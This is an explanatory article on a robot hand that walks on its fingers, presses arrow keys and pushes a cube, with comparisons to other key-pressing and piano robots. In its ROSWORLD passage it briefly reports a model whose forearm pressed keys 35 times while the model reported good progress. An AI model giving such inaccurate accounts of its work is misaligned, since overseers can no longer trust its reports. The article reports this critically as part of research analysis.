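To find out which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers compared seven versions in simulation. One was the full reward, and four left out the footprint objective, the lift objective, the direction objective, or both lift and direction. The last two came from a standard reward for ANYmal, the four-legged robot.

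They trained each version with the same twelve seeds, which are numbers that determine the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. A different seed can lead to a quite different gait, so a comparison based on one seed would reveal little. Every run was as long as the first stage of the walking policy's training. The researchers then tested each of the 84 resulting policies in 256 episodes on flat ground. The simulated hand, the policy's inputs and the random variation were the same throughout.

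The ANYmal reward includes a bonus for the time each foot spends in the air. In the version that *Isaac Gym* (2021) gives, the bonus is the time in the air minus half a second, so any step with less than half a second in the air lowers the score. That suits a large robot, but a finger stepping at 3.5 hertz completes a full cycle in 0.29 seconds, so every step would be penalised. This is one reason why a reward for a four-legged robot needs adapting before it is used on a hand.

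The researchers tested this reward twice, once adapted to the hand with its published weights and once with weights they had tuned. For the tuned version, they tried 24 random settings on two seeds, then ran the three fastest on six more seeds. The winning setting had four times the original bonus for time in the air, half the penalty for tilting, and no penalties for sliding feet or unwanted contact with the ground. Both versions measured tilt in the control frame, so the hand's tilted palm did not disadvantage them.

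The main measure was task speed, the average progress in the commanded direction. The researchers also measured how often the hand used all five fingers. An episode counted only if every fingertip touched down at least three times and spent at least 5% of the episode on the ground.

Finally, they checked whether each fingertip landed on its pad or rolled back onto the side where a person has a nail. They judged this from the fingertip's tilt during contact and counted 64 degrees or more as nail-side.

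| Comparison in simulation | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the full reward against the tuned four-legged reward | 0.65 cm/s faster | 0.26 to 1.02 |
| Speed with the footprint objective against without it | 0.79 cm/s faster | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| Use of all five fingers, ignoring nail-side contact, with the full reward against the tuned four-legged reward | 35 percentage points higher | 18 to 53 |
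| Use of all five fingers without the direction objective against with it | 31 percentage points higher | 7 to 52 |
| Average fingertip tilt with the footprint objective against without it | 8.8° further towards the nail | 1.4° to 15.9° |

The full reward beat the tuned four-legged one in 10 of the 12 seeds. If the two were equally good, the full reward would do at least this well by chance about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore real in the simulator but modest, at about 7% of the physical hand's walking speed, although the two speeds are not quite the same measure.

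The clearest part of the gain came from the footprint objective. Without it, the hand was slower and used all five fingers less often. Removing the lift objective, the direction objective or both had no proven effect on speed, though twelve seeds may be too few to detect a small benefit.

### Fingers that land on their nails

The results for finger contact with the ground were less favourable. On average, the hand used all five fingers more often with the tuned four-legged reward than with the researchers' own, though the difference was uncertain. With the four-legged reward, it also planted fingers on their nails more in all twelve seeds. When nail-side contacts are excluded, the researchers' reward leads by 35 percentage points.

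Counting contact this way seems reasonable, since a hand that walks on the backs of its fingertips is not using the surfaces meant for gripping, but the ranking depends on that choice. The researchers also selected the tuned reward for speed alone, regardless of whether the fingers landed on their nails. A search that considered both might have found a better four-legged reward.

The footprint objective did not solve the nail problem. At the weight the researchers used on the real hand, it made the average fingertip tilt 8.8 degrees further towards the nail. Doubling the weight made the hand use all five fingers more often and improved the contact of the worst fingertip. At 3.3 times the original weight, that contact improved further, but the hand used all five fingers less often than at double the weight. The effect of these higher weights on speed was unclear. The original weight was therefore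 probably too low for the best contact, at least in simulation, and nobody has tried a higher one on the real hand.

The direction objective looks harder to justify. Removing it increased the use of all five fingers by 31 percentage points, and six further comparisons at double the footprint weight showed no clear benefit from keeping it. The researchers kept it in the reward they report because they had already used it to train the policies for the real hand.

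### How fair the comparison was

Six of the tuned reward's twelve reported seeds had also been used to select it, which would tend to inflate its results. The researchers did not retune their own reward for the comparison and had fixed its weights during the earlier work on the real hand.

However, 24 random settings are not many for a reward with several weights, and using two seeds to choose among them is noisy. The researchers developed their own weights while working on this hand, so the weights for the two rewards were not chosen in the same way. A more thorough search could shrink the 0.65-centimetre gap.

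The comparison also covers only one kind of method for four-legged robots. The ANYmal reward neither uses mirror symmetry nor sets a schedule for the steps. The hand's shape is enough to argue against mirror symmetry without an experiment, but the case against prescribed timing is weaker. A schedule written for five unequal fingers might work well, and the researchers did not test one.

### From the simulator to the floor

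The researchers ran only the policy trained with their own reward on the real hand, after extra training to adapt it to the module on the hand's back. The advantages of 0.65 and 0.79 centimetres per second were therefore measured only in simulation. Beckendorf reports that the hand walked faster than with an adapted four-legged method but doesn't mention that this comparison was simulated. On real fingers, the tuned four-legged reward might have done worse, because the nail side of a finger could grip differently from the pad. It might also have done just as well, since a small error in the simulated friction or joints could outweigh a 7% difference.

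The hardware tests are evidence that a policy trained with this reward can make an unmodified hand walk, but not that the hand needs this reward to walk. They also cannot show which parts of the reward were necessary.

The researchers present the gamepad-steered runs over 14 surfaces as a qualitative demonstration. They show the hand crossing each surface but do not measure how reliably it does so. Öz also notes that the outdoor runs do not establish how consistently the hand would cope with unfamiliar terrain.

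The speed comes from a more controlled test on a mat 1.3 metres long, where an overhead camera recorded the hand's path but did not help it steer. Over 21 runs, the hand averaged 9.3 centimetres per second, or nearly half its length each second. DLR's *Crawler*, which the German Aerospace Center built using the fingers of one of its robot hands as legs, reaches 20 centimetres per second but relies on external power and computers.

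The hand does not walk straight, and the figure of 9.3 centimetres per second is its path speed, which counts all the distance it covers, including any in the wrong direction.

### Drifting to the right

Without a steering command, the hand turns right by about 6 degrees every second. At its average speed, it would walk in a circle with a radius of about 89 centimetres and return to its starting point after a minute. After 14 seconds, enough time to walk the length of the mat, it would face 84 degrees away from its original direction and would have moved about 88 centimetres forward and 80 centimetres to the right.

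The hand drifted to its own right whichever way it faced at the start. A sloping floor is therefore an unlikely cause, because it would push the hand towards the same side of the room each time. Beckendorf attributes the drift to the hand's geometry, but the researchers do not give a cause.

The unequal finger lengths could plausibly explain part of the drift, since they can easily make the hand push harder on one side. They may not explain all of it, because the simulated hand has the same shape and training should have favoured policies that compensated for it. The policy also receives the hand's rotation rate, which gives it some information about an unwanted turn. A remaining difference between the simulated and real hands, such as slightly more friction under one finger, could explain why the compensation falls short. Comparing the drift in simulation with the drift on the mat would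 help to settle this.

The operator can correct the drift by adding a constant left-turn command, after which the hand walks nearly straight. Turning remains uneven, because a stronger right-turn command produces a faster right turn, but the left turn stops getting faster beyond a certain point. The ETH hand has to learn each direction separately because it lacks the mirror symmetry that let Wei and colleagues reuse a good right turn as a left turn on their robot.

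The researchers also tested automatic steering. The operator chooses a heading, and a simple program compares it with the heading from the motion sensor on the hand's back:

turn command = gain × (desired heading − current heading) + drift correction

The program gives a stronger turning command the further the hand is from the desired heading. It also keeps the command within the range used in training, because the policy might behave unpredictably outside it.

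This limit gives the hand less range for turning left than for turning right. As an invented example, suppose the policy accepts turn commands of up to 20 units in either direction, and cancelling the drift takes 6 units to the left. That leaves 14 units for an actual left turn and 26 for a right turn, from 6 on the left to 20 on the right.

In five trials, the hand reached its new heading when commanded to turn 15 degrees to either side or 30 degrees to the right. It fell short on the 30-degree left turns. An operator could work around this by making a large left turn in smaller stages or by turning right the long way round. A better solution would be to remove the drift, which would free the whole range of commands for steering.

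### Getting up after a fall

A hand that works away from its arm needs to get up by itself when it falls. The researchers tested the recovery policy by placing the real hand in fallen positions, with its fingers curled and its motors off. The hand got back onto its fingertips in 21 of 25 trials. Beckendorf reports that each successful recovery took less than twenty seconds.

The hand recovered from 11 of 14 falls onto its thumb side and 10 of 11 onto its wrist side. With so few trials, the difference is too small to show that recovering from the thumb side is harder. In all four failures, the fingers caught on one another and the hand stalled. This probably happens because the curled fingers lie close together and have to unfold past each other while the hand's weight presses on some of them.

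The real hand recovered in 84% of its 25 trials overall, with an approximate 95% interval of 65% to 94%. In simulation it recovered in 28 of 32 trials (88%), with an interval of about 72% to 95%. The policy may have worked almost as well on the real hand as in simulation, but the trials are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

For practical use, the type of failure matters as much as the rate. A hand that stalls with its fingers tangled may be able to relax them and try again, in which case it would recover from most falls within a few attempts. If it stays tangled, someone has to fetch it. The trials also began from positions that the researchers had arranged, whereas a hand that slips on gravel could end up with a finger trapped under its palm or wedged between two stones.

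## Pressing keys and pushing a cube while standing

In self-supported manipulation, some fingers carry the hand while others act on an object, whereas in walking all the fingers take turns at the same job. Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann (2026) tested self-supported manipulation with the keyboard and the plastic cube in *Fingers as Legs*. They counted successes and failures for the keys, but describe only successes for the cube.

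Engineers have already trained four-legged robots to press buttons, open doors and move objects with a leg. Those robots have the same trade-off, because a leg that presses a button no longer supports the body. Robots that type or play the piano mostly avoid it, since an arm holds the hand over the keys.

### What lifting a finger costs

When one finger lifts, the other four support the machine's weight of 8 newtons, and the average load on each fingertip rises from 1.6 to 2.0 newtons. This is far below the roughly 15 newtons a fingertip can exert.

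Balance suffers more, since the support polygon loses a corner. As a simplified example, suppose the fingertips form a regular pentagon, each 5 centimetres from the centre. The nearest edge is then

5 × cos 36° = 4.0 cm

from the centre. When one finger lifts, the edge on that side runs straight between its two neighbours, at a distance of

5 × cos 72° = 1.5 cm.

Each remaining finger carries 25% more load, but the hand can lean 62% less far towards the missing finger. These figures are only a guide because the real fingertips do not form a regular pentagon.

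The balance changes again when the fingertip meets the key, because the key pushes back. Suppose it pushes up with a force F at a distance d from the point below the centre of mass. The other fingers then carry the weight W minus F, and the point around which their share of the load balances moves away from the key by

shift = F × d / (W − F).

A stiff mechanical key needs about 0.6 newtons; *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tactile Robotics* (Church, Lloyd and colleagues, 2020) gives this figure for the keyboard in an earlier typing experiment. Pressing a key 8 centimetres away shifts the load by 0.6 × 8 / 7.4, or about 0.6 centimetres, away from the weak side. A light press therefore steadies the hand a little, much as touching a wall steadies a person standing on one leg.

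A hard press does the opposite. In the pentagon example, the far edge is 4.0 centimetres from the centre, and the shift reaches it when the finger presses with about 2.7 newtons. If the finger presses harder, the hand starts to tip over backwards. A finger can press with up to 15 newtons, so it could tip the hand over with less than a fifth of its strength, which is another reason for the keyboard policy's lower speed limit.

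### Pressing keys by position alone

The keyboard policy receives seven numbers in addition to the 46 that all the skills share. Four of them identify the requested key. The number for that key is 1 and the others are 0, and all four are 0 when there is no command. The remaining three give the position of the pressing fingertip relative to the palm. With eight samples of each, the policy has

(46 + 7) × 8 = 424 inputs.

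During training, the policy learned four press positions, one for each arrow key. The software uses forward kinematics to calculate the fingertip's position from the joint angles and the lengths of the finger's segments, without any information about the keyboard.

Before each block of tests, an operator therefore made trial presses and moved the keyboard until the keys lay under the learned positions. After that, pressing the right keys depended on both the hand and the keyboard staying in place.

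If all the supporting fingertips slid half a centimetre across the table together, the joint angles and the calculated position of the pressing fingertip would stay the same, and the tilt and rotation readings would return to their old values. Nothing in the policy's input would then show the slide, and the next press would land half a centimetre off. The operator would have to line up the keyboard again to correct this.

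The keyboard sends a signal over USB whenever a key goes down. The researchers used these signals to score the test but did not feed them to the policy. After a wrong press, the policy has no information that anything went wrong, so it cannot try again or aim differently next time.

The training reward has four positive parts. The policy earns points for moving the fingertip towards the requested key, pushing the key further down, pressing it far enough to register, and supporting the hand with the other fingertips. The first two probably matter most early in training. An untrained finger would rarely press the right key by luck, so if only completed presses earned points, the policy would rarely receive a reward to learn from.

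The penalties cover pressing a wrong key, touching the keycaps with any other part of the hand, and losing the stance. Without the penalty for stray contact, the policy could score more easily, for example by leaning on the keyboard or hitting the key with a knuckle.

### Thirty-two commands in 72.5 seconds

For the main test, the researchers fixed the aligned keyboard in place, and an operator sent the four arrow commands in mixed order. A press counted as correct if it activated the commanded key. Pressing a wrong key or running out of time counted as a failure.

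The hand pressed the correct key on 29 of 32 consecutive commands over 72.5 seconds, and nobody realigned the keyboard during that time. It kept its stance well while one finger worked, never tilting by more than 7.7 degrees. The software that ends a fall recovery counts any tilt below 10 degrees as upright.

The success rate is 91%, with an approximate 95% interval of 76% to 97%. That interval assumes that each press succeeds or fails independently of the others, but the errors suggest that the presses were not independent.

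All three failures came after the Up command, and in all three the finger hit the adjacent Right Shift key. If the four commands were equally common and failures struck at random, the chance of all three falling on the same key would be about

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

or 6%. The chance of also hitting the same neighbouring key each time would be lower still. Three errors are not many to reason from, but the pattern fits the researchers' explanation, which is that the finger pressed in slightly the wrong place.

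Such an offset could have affected all four presses or only Up. If the hand slid, or the operator left the keyboard slightly out of line, all four presses would shift by the same amount, and Up would fail alone only if its press position had the least room to spare on that side. Or the error may have been limited to Up, for example because the finger is less accurate in the posture that reaches that key. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

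A misplaced target or keyboard would be easier to fix than random slips, which would call for a steadier finger or a firmer stance. Moving the target or keyboard by a few millimetres could remove all three errors at once. But an offset also makes the 91% harder to generalise, because the figure then depends on where the keyboard was placed as well as on the hand. The hand might have pressed all 32 keys correctly with slightly better alignment, or missed every Up with slightly worse alignment.

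The test ran at about 26 commands a minute, or one every 2.3 seconds. The median delay between a command and the resulting keystroke was only 0.25 seconds for correct presses, including the time the signal took to travel and register. In that time the policy acts about 12 times, and its speed limit allows it to move a joint's target by at most

1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35 radians,

or 20 degrees. The fingertip must therefore wait fairly close to the keys.

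A typical press took about a ninth of the time between commands. The hand spent the rest returning the finger and waiting for the next command. Since the operator set the pace, 26 commands a minute may be well below the hand's maximum.

The hand later used the same method to enter the moves for two levels of Sokoban.

### What counts as typing

The subheading of DeGeurin's article on the hand says that it "can type on a keyboard". In ordinary use, typing covers three abilities that a robot may have separately:

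- **Pressing a known key.** The robot knows where the key is and has to push it down without touching others.
- **Finding keys on a keyboard.** The robot has to work out where each key is by sight or touch, and correct itself if the keyboard moves.
- **Entering text.** The robot has to produce words and sentences, which takes many keys in the right order and some way of dealing with mistakes.

The ETH hand can press a known key. The operator had brought the keys to the finger, so the hand did not find them itself, and it did not enter text.

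The hand's 26 commands a minute would be roughly five words a minute, since typing speeds usually count five keystrokes as a word. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives an average of 40 to 80 words a minute for professional keyboard work.

Even five words a minute would be a generous estimate, because the arrow keys are unusually easy to reach. They sit close together, and one finger can reach all four from a fixed stance. A row of ten letter keys on a full-size keyboard is about 19 centimetres wide, nearly the length of the hand, so the hand would probably have to shift its feet to reach both ends. Each shift would spoil the alignment that the learned press positions depend on.

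Typing a capital letter with the Shift key would be harder, because the hand would have to hold down two keys at once while standing on three fingers, with an average load of up to 2.7 newtons on each. The support polygon would shrink to a triangle. The researchers trained the policy to press one key at a time, so nobody knows whether the hand could type capitals this way.

### Finding the keys by touch or sight

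In 2020, Church and his co-authors worked on finding keys by touch. They fitted a soft artificial fingertip to a robot arm and put 3D-printed Braille caps on a keyboard. A camera inside the fingertip filmed 331 small pins that moved when the surface touched something, and this image was the policy's only information about its surroundings. The arm started over a random part of the keyboard. It had to tap a key lightly enough not to activate it, recognise the Braille pattern, move towards the requested key and press it.

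In the easier version, each movement took the fingertip to the exact centre of a neighbouring key. After about an hour of practice on the real arm, the robot typed all 24 possible orders of the four arrow keys without an error, a total of 96 presses averaging 2.6 steps each. After about four hours of practice on the letters and the space bar, its accuracy was 98.5% to 99.2%, depending on the learning method.

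In the harder version, the policy chose how far to move, so the fingertip could land on the edge of a key or between two keys. Accuracy on the arrow keys fell to 94%. Letters were impractical because, by Church and colleagues' estimate, the arm would have needed about 60 hours of training.

The arm's 94% is close to the ETH hand's 91%, and neither test was large enough to show a real difference. The tasks were quite different, though. The arm had to find the key from a random starting point, while the ETH hand's keyboard was lined up in advance. But the arm had a fixed base, and the ETH hand had to keep itself upright.

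In the Braille experiment, when Church and his co-authors allowed large movements, their policies tended to leap towards the requested key and make little use of the touch image. This worked often enough to earn a fairly high reward, so training got stuck on that strategy. Limiting the size of each movement reduced the problem. The ETH policy has no touch image, and every press is a blind movement to a remembered place. The Braille result suggests that such movements can often succeed, but also that a good score on them is little evidence that a robot can find a key.

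*ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general AI models could operate a computer through a robot. The robot, keyboard and mouse were simulated, but the computer ran real software. The models received pictures from two cameras and readings from the robot, but not the locations of the keys. They controlled either one arm with a rigid probe or two arms with robot hands. The 40 tasks included editing documents and changing settings, so success required all three parts of typing.

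The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 39 tasks when it could send keystrokes and mouse clicks directly to the computer. It completed 23 with the probe and 28 with the hands, so knowing what to type was clearly not the main obstacle. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11 with the probe and 3 with the hands, and two of the five models completed none with either.

For every model, the most common fault was a press that activated no key. The two GPT models did this in 27% to 32% of attempts and hit a wrong target in 4% to 7%. The ETH hand always activated a key, but it was the wrong one on 9% of commands. The likely reason is that a robot judging distances from camera images often stops above a key or lands in a gap, whereas an operator had already placed the ETH hand's keys where its finger would come down.

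*ROSWORLD* also shows why the ETH reward penalises stray contact. When using the probe, two of the weaker models made 29% to 34% of their key presses with the arm or the probe's shaft instead of its tip. In one case, a model's forearm lay across the keyboard and pressed keys 35 times while the model reported good progress.

The general models were also slow. An attempt that used all 100 decisions took two to five hours, or one to three minutes per decision, and the simulator paused the physics while the model computed its answer. A small policy that runs 50 times a second, like the one on the ETH hand, can react while the hand is wobbling. A more practical design might combine the two, using a camera-based system to find the key and a fast policy to press it.

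Ma and colleagues briefly describe a project closer to the ETH method, in which a small robot arm called the SO-101 learned to press letter keys from a fixed map of their positions. The arm covers more keys than the ETH hand, but it holds the pressing tip in place.

### A hand that types for its wearer

A person using a prosthetic hand can find the keys and spell the words themselves. *DigiArm* (Zadok, Naamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D-printed prosthetic hand that costs about $250 and is built for pressing computer and piano keys. Its wrist can swing from side to side, and the wearer can adjust the gaps between the fingers.

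Eleven people without amputations wore the prosthesis under their own arm. Cameras tracked markers on their hand, and the prosthesis copied the hand's movements. Each person typed a sentence of three to five words and played six to eight notes on a piano. They did both tasks in three setups: with the prosthesis's fingers parallel, with finger spacing they had chosen, and with adjustable spacing and a moving wrist.

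Unlike the ETH hand, the robot hand these participants used did enter text, but the participants looked for the keys, chose the letters and directed each finger themselves. The main result, on comfort, is that with adjustable fingers and a moving wrist they made 19% less of the extra elbow and shoulder movement that people use to make up for a stiff prosthesis. Zadok and colleagues do not report how fast or how accurately the participants typed.

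DigiArm's fingers can press with up to 3.6 newtons, six times what the stiff keys in the Braille experiment needed. That extra force is harmless when a hand is on a person's arm, but in the pentagon example it would be enough to tip the ETH hand over.

### Robots that play the piano

Piano-playing robots offer better measurements. A piano needs accurate presses, as a keyboard does, and it also needs them at the right time. Researchers usually score a performance with a number called F1, which combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of pressed keys that were correct. Recall, R, is the share of required notes that the robot played. Then

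F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

If a robot should play 20 notes and presses 18 keys, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 0.83 (15/18) and its recall is 0.75 (15/20). Its F1 score is then 0.79, where 1 is a perfect performance.

In *HandelBot*, Xie, Qi and Sadigh (2026) taught two robot hands on two arms to play five well-known pieces. The arms followed a prepared path along the keyboard, and three fingers on each hand pressed the keys. As at ETH, training began in simulation. The simulation-trained policy scored between 0.05 and 0.29, depending on the piece, when it ran on the real hands and responded to live sensor readings. Replaying a recording of its simulated finger movements worked better, but the fingers still often hit the wrong keys.

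They improved the recorded movements in two stages. First, they played the piece on the real piano and compared the intended keys with the ones that went down. If a finger had landed too far to the left, a program moved its sideways joint slightly to the right for that part of the piece. The program repeated this process, making smaller corrections each time. In the second stage, a new policy learned to make small adjustments to the finger movements, using the piano's electronic signal as its reward.

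With both stages, the robot scored 0.81 on a 16-second version of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" after 30 minutes of practice on the real piano. Across the five pieces, the full method did 1.8 times as well as using the simulated movements directly.

The first stage looks well suited to fixing the ETH hand's trouble with the Up key, because the keyboard's USB signal carries the same kind of information as the piano's. If an Up command activated Right Shift, a program could move the press position for Up a millimetre or two away from Right Shift and repeat this until the errors stopped. This would not require a camera or new training in simulation. It could also compensate for a hand that had slid, as long as the finger still landed on a key. If the finger landed in a gap, there would be no signal, and the program could not tell which way to correct. Xie and colleagues likewise found that their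 sideways corrections could not repair missed presses.

The low scores in *HandelBot* also make the ETH result look more impressive. The ETH researchers moved their keyboard policy from simulation to the real hand, and it pressed the right key nine times out of ten. They had measured the real joints and fingertips beforehand, which probably helped, but the task was also easier. The ETH hand had only four targets and no rhythm to keep, and the operator's trial presses had already removed much of the sideways error that the piano robot had to correct for itself.

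In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*, Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation, ran it on the real robot, used the recordings to correct the simulator, and repeated the cycle. Their robot reached an average F1 of 0.881 on several simple pieces, including "Happy Birthday" and "Ode to Joy". The ETH researchers instead calibrated their simulator with separate tests of the joints and fingertips. Recordings of actual key presses might have revealed the error on the Up key.

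By the same formula, 29 correct presses out of 32 commands would give the ETH hand an F1 of 0.91. This doesn't make it better than the piano-playing robots, because their scores also fall when they play the right note at the wrong moment. The ETH hand only had to press the key before time ran out.

A pianist also controls how hard each finger strikes. DeGeurin (2026), in *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots*, describes a robot hand at the University of Pennsylvania that uses artificial muscles to strike piano keys with varying intensity. Computer keys do not require this, since any press that goes deep enough has the same result. Loud notes would be especially difficult for a hand standing on its own fingers, because a harder strike also disturbs its balance more.

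### Pushing a cube to a target

In the cube test, the hand had to walk because the targets were 10 to 40 centimetres away, too far for it to push the cube there while standing in place. The cube was 4 centimetres wide and weighed 41.4 grams, about a twentieth of the hand's weight. A single policy learned to approach the cube, make contact and push, so no person or program had to switch between walking and pushing.

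Moving the cube takes little strength. If the friction coefficient between the cube and the table is 0.3, a plausible value for plastic on a smooth surface, a push of

0.3 × 0.41 = 0.12 newtons

will keep it sliding. That is a fifth of the force that the stiff computer key needed, and it acts sideways near the ground, where it has little leverage to tip the hand. The hard part is steering. A cube turns when something pushes it off centre, and it then drifts to one side. The hand has to keep adjusting its own path to stay behind the cube while its fingers continue to carry its weight.

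For this it relied on the overhead camera, which tracked the cube and a marker on the hand's back. This system gave the policy nine extra numbers describing the cube's position relative to the hand, the cube's velocity, and the distance and direction from the cube to the target.

Camera measurements arrive late and contain errors, so the researchers simulated the delays and errors too. The simulated camera took 60 pictures a second, and the policy used the last measurement until a new one came. Measurements arrived 20 to 60 milliseconds late, 3% went missing, and the positions had an added error of about 2 millimetres. At its average walking speed, the hand would move 5.6 millimetres during the longest delay.

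The reward gave points for approaching the cube, moving it towards the target and keeping it there. It also kept the terms for supporting the hand and moving smoothly.

The researchers counted a delivery when the cube came within 2 centimetres of the target and then stayed within 5 centimetres for one second while the hand kept pushing. They report 15 deliveries, in which the cube ended up an average of 17 millimetres from the target, less than half its width. The errors ranged from 5 to 37 millimetres.

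Some cubes therefore entered the 2-centimetre circle and left it before the second was over, which the rule allowed. If the real camera was about as accurate as the simulated one, its errors explain only a small part of the 17 millimetres. The rest probably comes from the pushing, since a hand that moves in steps cannot easily make a last correction of a few millimetres. This accuracy would be enough for clearing an object out of the way, but not for placing a part in a socket.

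The paper presents the deliveries as a demonstration and gives no failure rate. Only successful attempts count as deliveries, so the 15 results show how accurate the hand was when it succeeded, not how often it succeeded. If it made only 15 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would start at about 80%, but if it needed 30, the rate would be only 50%. The cube test is weaker evidence of reliability than the keyboard test, even though the task is more varied.

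Unlike the keyboard policy, the cube policy receives the object's position relative to the hand. With the same information about the keyboard, a policy could detect that the hand had slid and adjust where it presses. Kazemipour and colleagues suggest using vision to line up the keyboard automatically. They also want to move the tracking onto the hand, because the hand can currently push objects only where the overhead camera can see them.

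## What "playing a video game" and "autonomous" meant

The hand completed its two Sokoban levels with the same arrow-key policy it used in the 32-command keyboard test. An operator sent the moves, and the hand pressed the keys without seeing the screen or the keyboard. Several news articles described this as playing a video game, and some called the hand autonomous. How well either description fits depends on what playing the game requires and who or what did each part.

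### How Sokoban works

Sokoban takes place on a grid of squares seen from above. The player moves a figure one square at a time with the four arrow keys. If a box is in the way and the square on the far side is free, the figure pushes the box. It cannot push two boxes at once or pull one. The level is complete when every box stands on a target.

Because the figure cannot pull, some mistakes are permanent. *PACE* (2026), a paper on how AI systems time their decisions, gives the example of a box in a corner, which the figure can no longer move. The small level below has walls on all four sides and contains such a trap.

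| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | wall | empty | target |
| **Middle row** | empty | box | empty |
| **Bottom row** | empty | figure | empty |

The box has to move one square up and one square to the right. The figure is already below the box, so pressing Up first would move the box up beside the target, but it would also make the level unsolvable. The figure would then have to stand in the top left square to push the box right, or directly above the box to push it back down, and both of those squares are walls.

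The solution uses the same two pushes in the opposite order: Left, Up, Right, Down, Right, Up. The first Right pushes the box under the target, and the last Up pushes it into place. The other four presses only move the figure around the box.

A program can find such traps before it makes a move. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) describes one method, which starts with a box on the target and pulls it backwards in every direction the walls allow. If the pulled box can never reach a square, a box pushed onto that square can never reach the target. In the example, only three of the eight open squares are safe for the box: the target, the square below it and the square where the box starts.

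The example has 56 possible positions of figure and box, so a computer could quickly check them all. The number grows very quickly with the size of the level. Ten boxes and a figure on 60 open squares have almost 4 trillion possible positions. Joseph Culberson proved in the 1990s that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest puzzles that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* proves that this holds even when the level contains no fixed obstacles. In some levels, the shortest solution is so long that writing it down would take an impractical amount of time.

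Sokoban is therefore difficult because of the planning. Players can take as long as they need, and most can press an arrow key without thinking, but pressing the keys was the difficult part for the ETH hand.

### What the operator did

Playing a game like this requires seeing the state of the game, choosing a move and carrying it out, but the hand only carried out the moves.

Kazemipour and colleagues report that the operator sent the optimal (shortest) solutions, which took 9 moves for the one-box level and 12 for the two-box level. So a person or a program, not the robot hand, had already solved both levels. The hand's policy received no information about walls, boxes or targets, so it would have made the same movements if the arrow keys had been moving a cursor through a text document.

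Planning either level takes a computer little work. Four keys allow 4⁹ = 262,144 sequences of nine presses and 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences of twelve. An ordinary laptop could try them all quickly, and a program that skipped positions it had already reached would have far less to do. With 20 open squares, for example, two boxes and a figure can be arranged in only 3,420 ways.

A simple program could therefore have replaced the operator if someone had first entered the level's layout. The whole system would then have chosen its own moves, although the hand would have been the same.

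### Twelve correct presses in a row

For the hand, the harder part of a longer level is pressing every key correctly. It pressed the right key on 29 of 32 commands in the earlier test. If each press succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of 12 correct presses in a row is

(29/32)¹² = 0.31,

or 31%. For nine presses it is 41%, and for both levels without an error it is 13%.

These figures are rough because 32 commands are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The chance of 12 successful presses in a row is about 4% if the success rate for a single press is 76%, the lower end of the interval, and 69% if it is 97%, the upper end.

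The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All three errors in the test came after the Up command, so the chance of completing a level probably depends on how often its solution goes up. If eight of the 32 commands were Up, the hand pressed Up correctly five times out of eight and the other keys correctly every time. At those rates, it would complete a level with one Up about 63% of the time, but a level with four Ups only 15% of the time. With a better-aligned keyboard, it might have completed almost any short level.

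Kazemipour and colleagues do not report how many attempts the two levels took. Even if each attempt had only a 31% chance of success, the hand would succeed at least once in five attempts 84% of the time. The completed levels are good evidence that the hand can press a dozen keys in a set order while standing on its other fingers, but they do not show how reliably it does so.

The effect of an error depends on the position and on whether anyone is watching. When the hand missed Up in the earlier test, it pressed Right Shift, which a Sokoban program would probably ignore. The figure would then not move, and an operator who noticed could send Up again. A program that sent a prepared list of moves without checking the screen would continue from the wrong square.

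In the example level, missing the first Up would leave the level solvable, because none of the later presses would then move the box. Missing the Left at the start would make it unsolvable, because the figure would still be under the box and the next press, Up, would push the box up. Reliable play therefore requires feedback on the result of each press, which the policy did not have.

### Whether choosing the moves is still hard

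Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, were poor at Sokoban until recently. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested several on 55 levels with one to four boxes. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12.7% of them and o1-mini 10.9%, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, solved none.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removed almost all of the difficulty, and models still failed. Each level was a straight corridor with the figure at one end, the target at the other and one box in between, so a model only had to write the same direction the right number of times. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, turned in four directions, with eight attempts at each. The models did worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

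The main cause was miscounting. Monti and colleagues explain the decline with the same arithmetic that applies to the hand's key presses. If a model has a small chance p of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through n squares is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per square, the chance of making no errors is 78% over 25 squares and 37% over 100. The researchers also let GPT-5-mini pass the problem to a conventional planning program. This helped only a little, because the model often described the corridor incorrectly and the program then solved the wrong level.

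All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the 25-move figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, which did not include Sokoban, GPT-6 Astra did much better when it sent keystrokes directly than when it acted through a simulated robot. This suggests that physical control is now often a bigger obstacle than deciding what to press.

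Small Sokoban levels, such as those that take 9 or 12 moves, have never been very hard for programs written to solve them, though some large levels with many boxes are still too hard for any program. *PACE* used a solver to calculate the shortest solutions for its test levels. Adding one to the ETH system would have made the description "plays a video game" more accurate without making the robotics much more impressive.

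### A robot that learns Atari games

A machine from Keen Technologies, an American AI company, does all three jobs, although its mechanics are much simpler. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that works an ordinary Atari joystick. Two small motors tilt the stick and a third presses the fire button. The joystick controls games on a 5-inch screen, a camera films the screen, and a learning program on a desktop computer chooses what the motors do.

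The program gets its information about the game from the camera. Coded squares around the picture, similar to QR codes, mark the edges of the game and show when the score changes. The program can choose among 18 actions, the nine positions of the stick with or without the fire button. It usually picks the action it predicts will earn the most points, but about 1.6% of the time it tries one at random, in case another action works better.

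The whole system costs less than $1,000 to build, according to Javed and colleagues, and the purchased parts for the joystick robot cost about $400. The WUJI hand alone costs $16,000. The hand can do many things besides move a joystick, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows how little hardware a robot needs to play a game.

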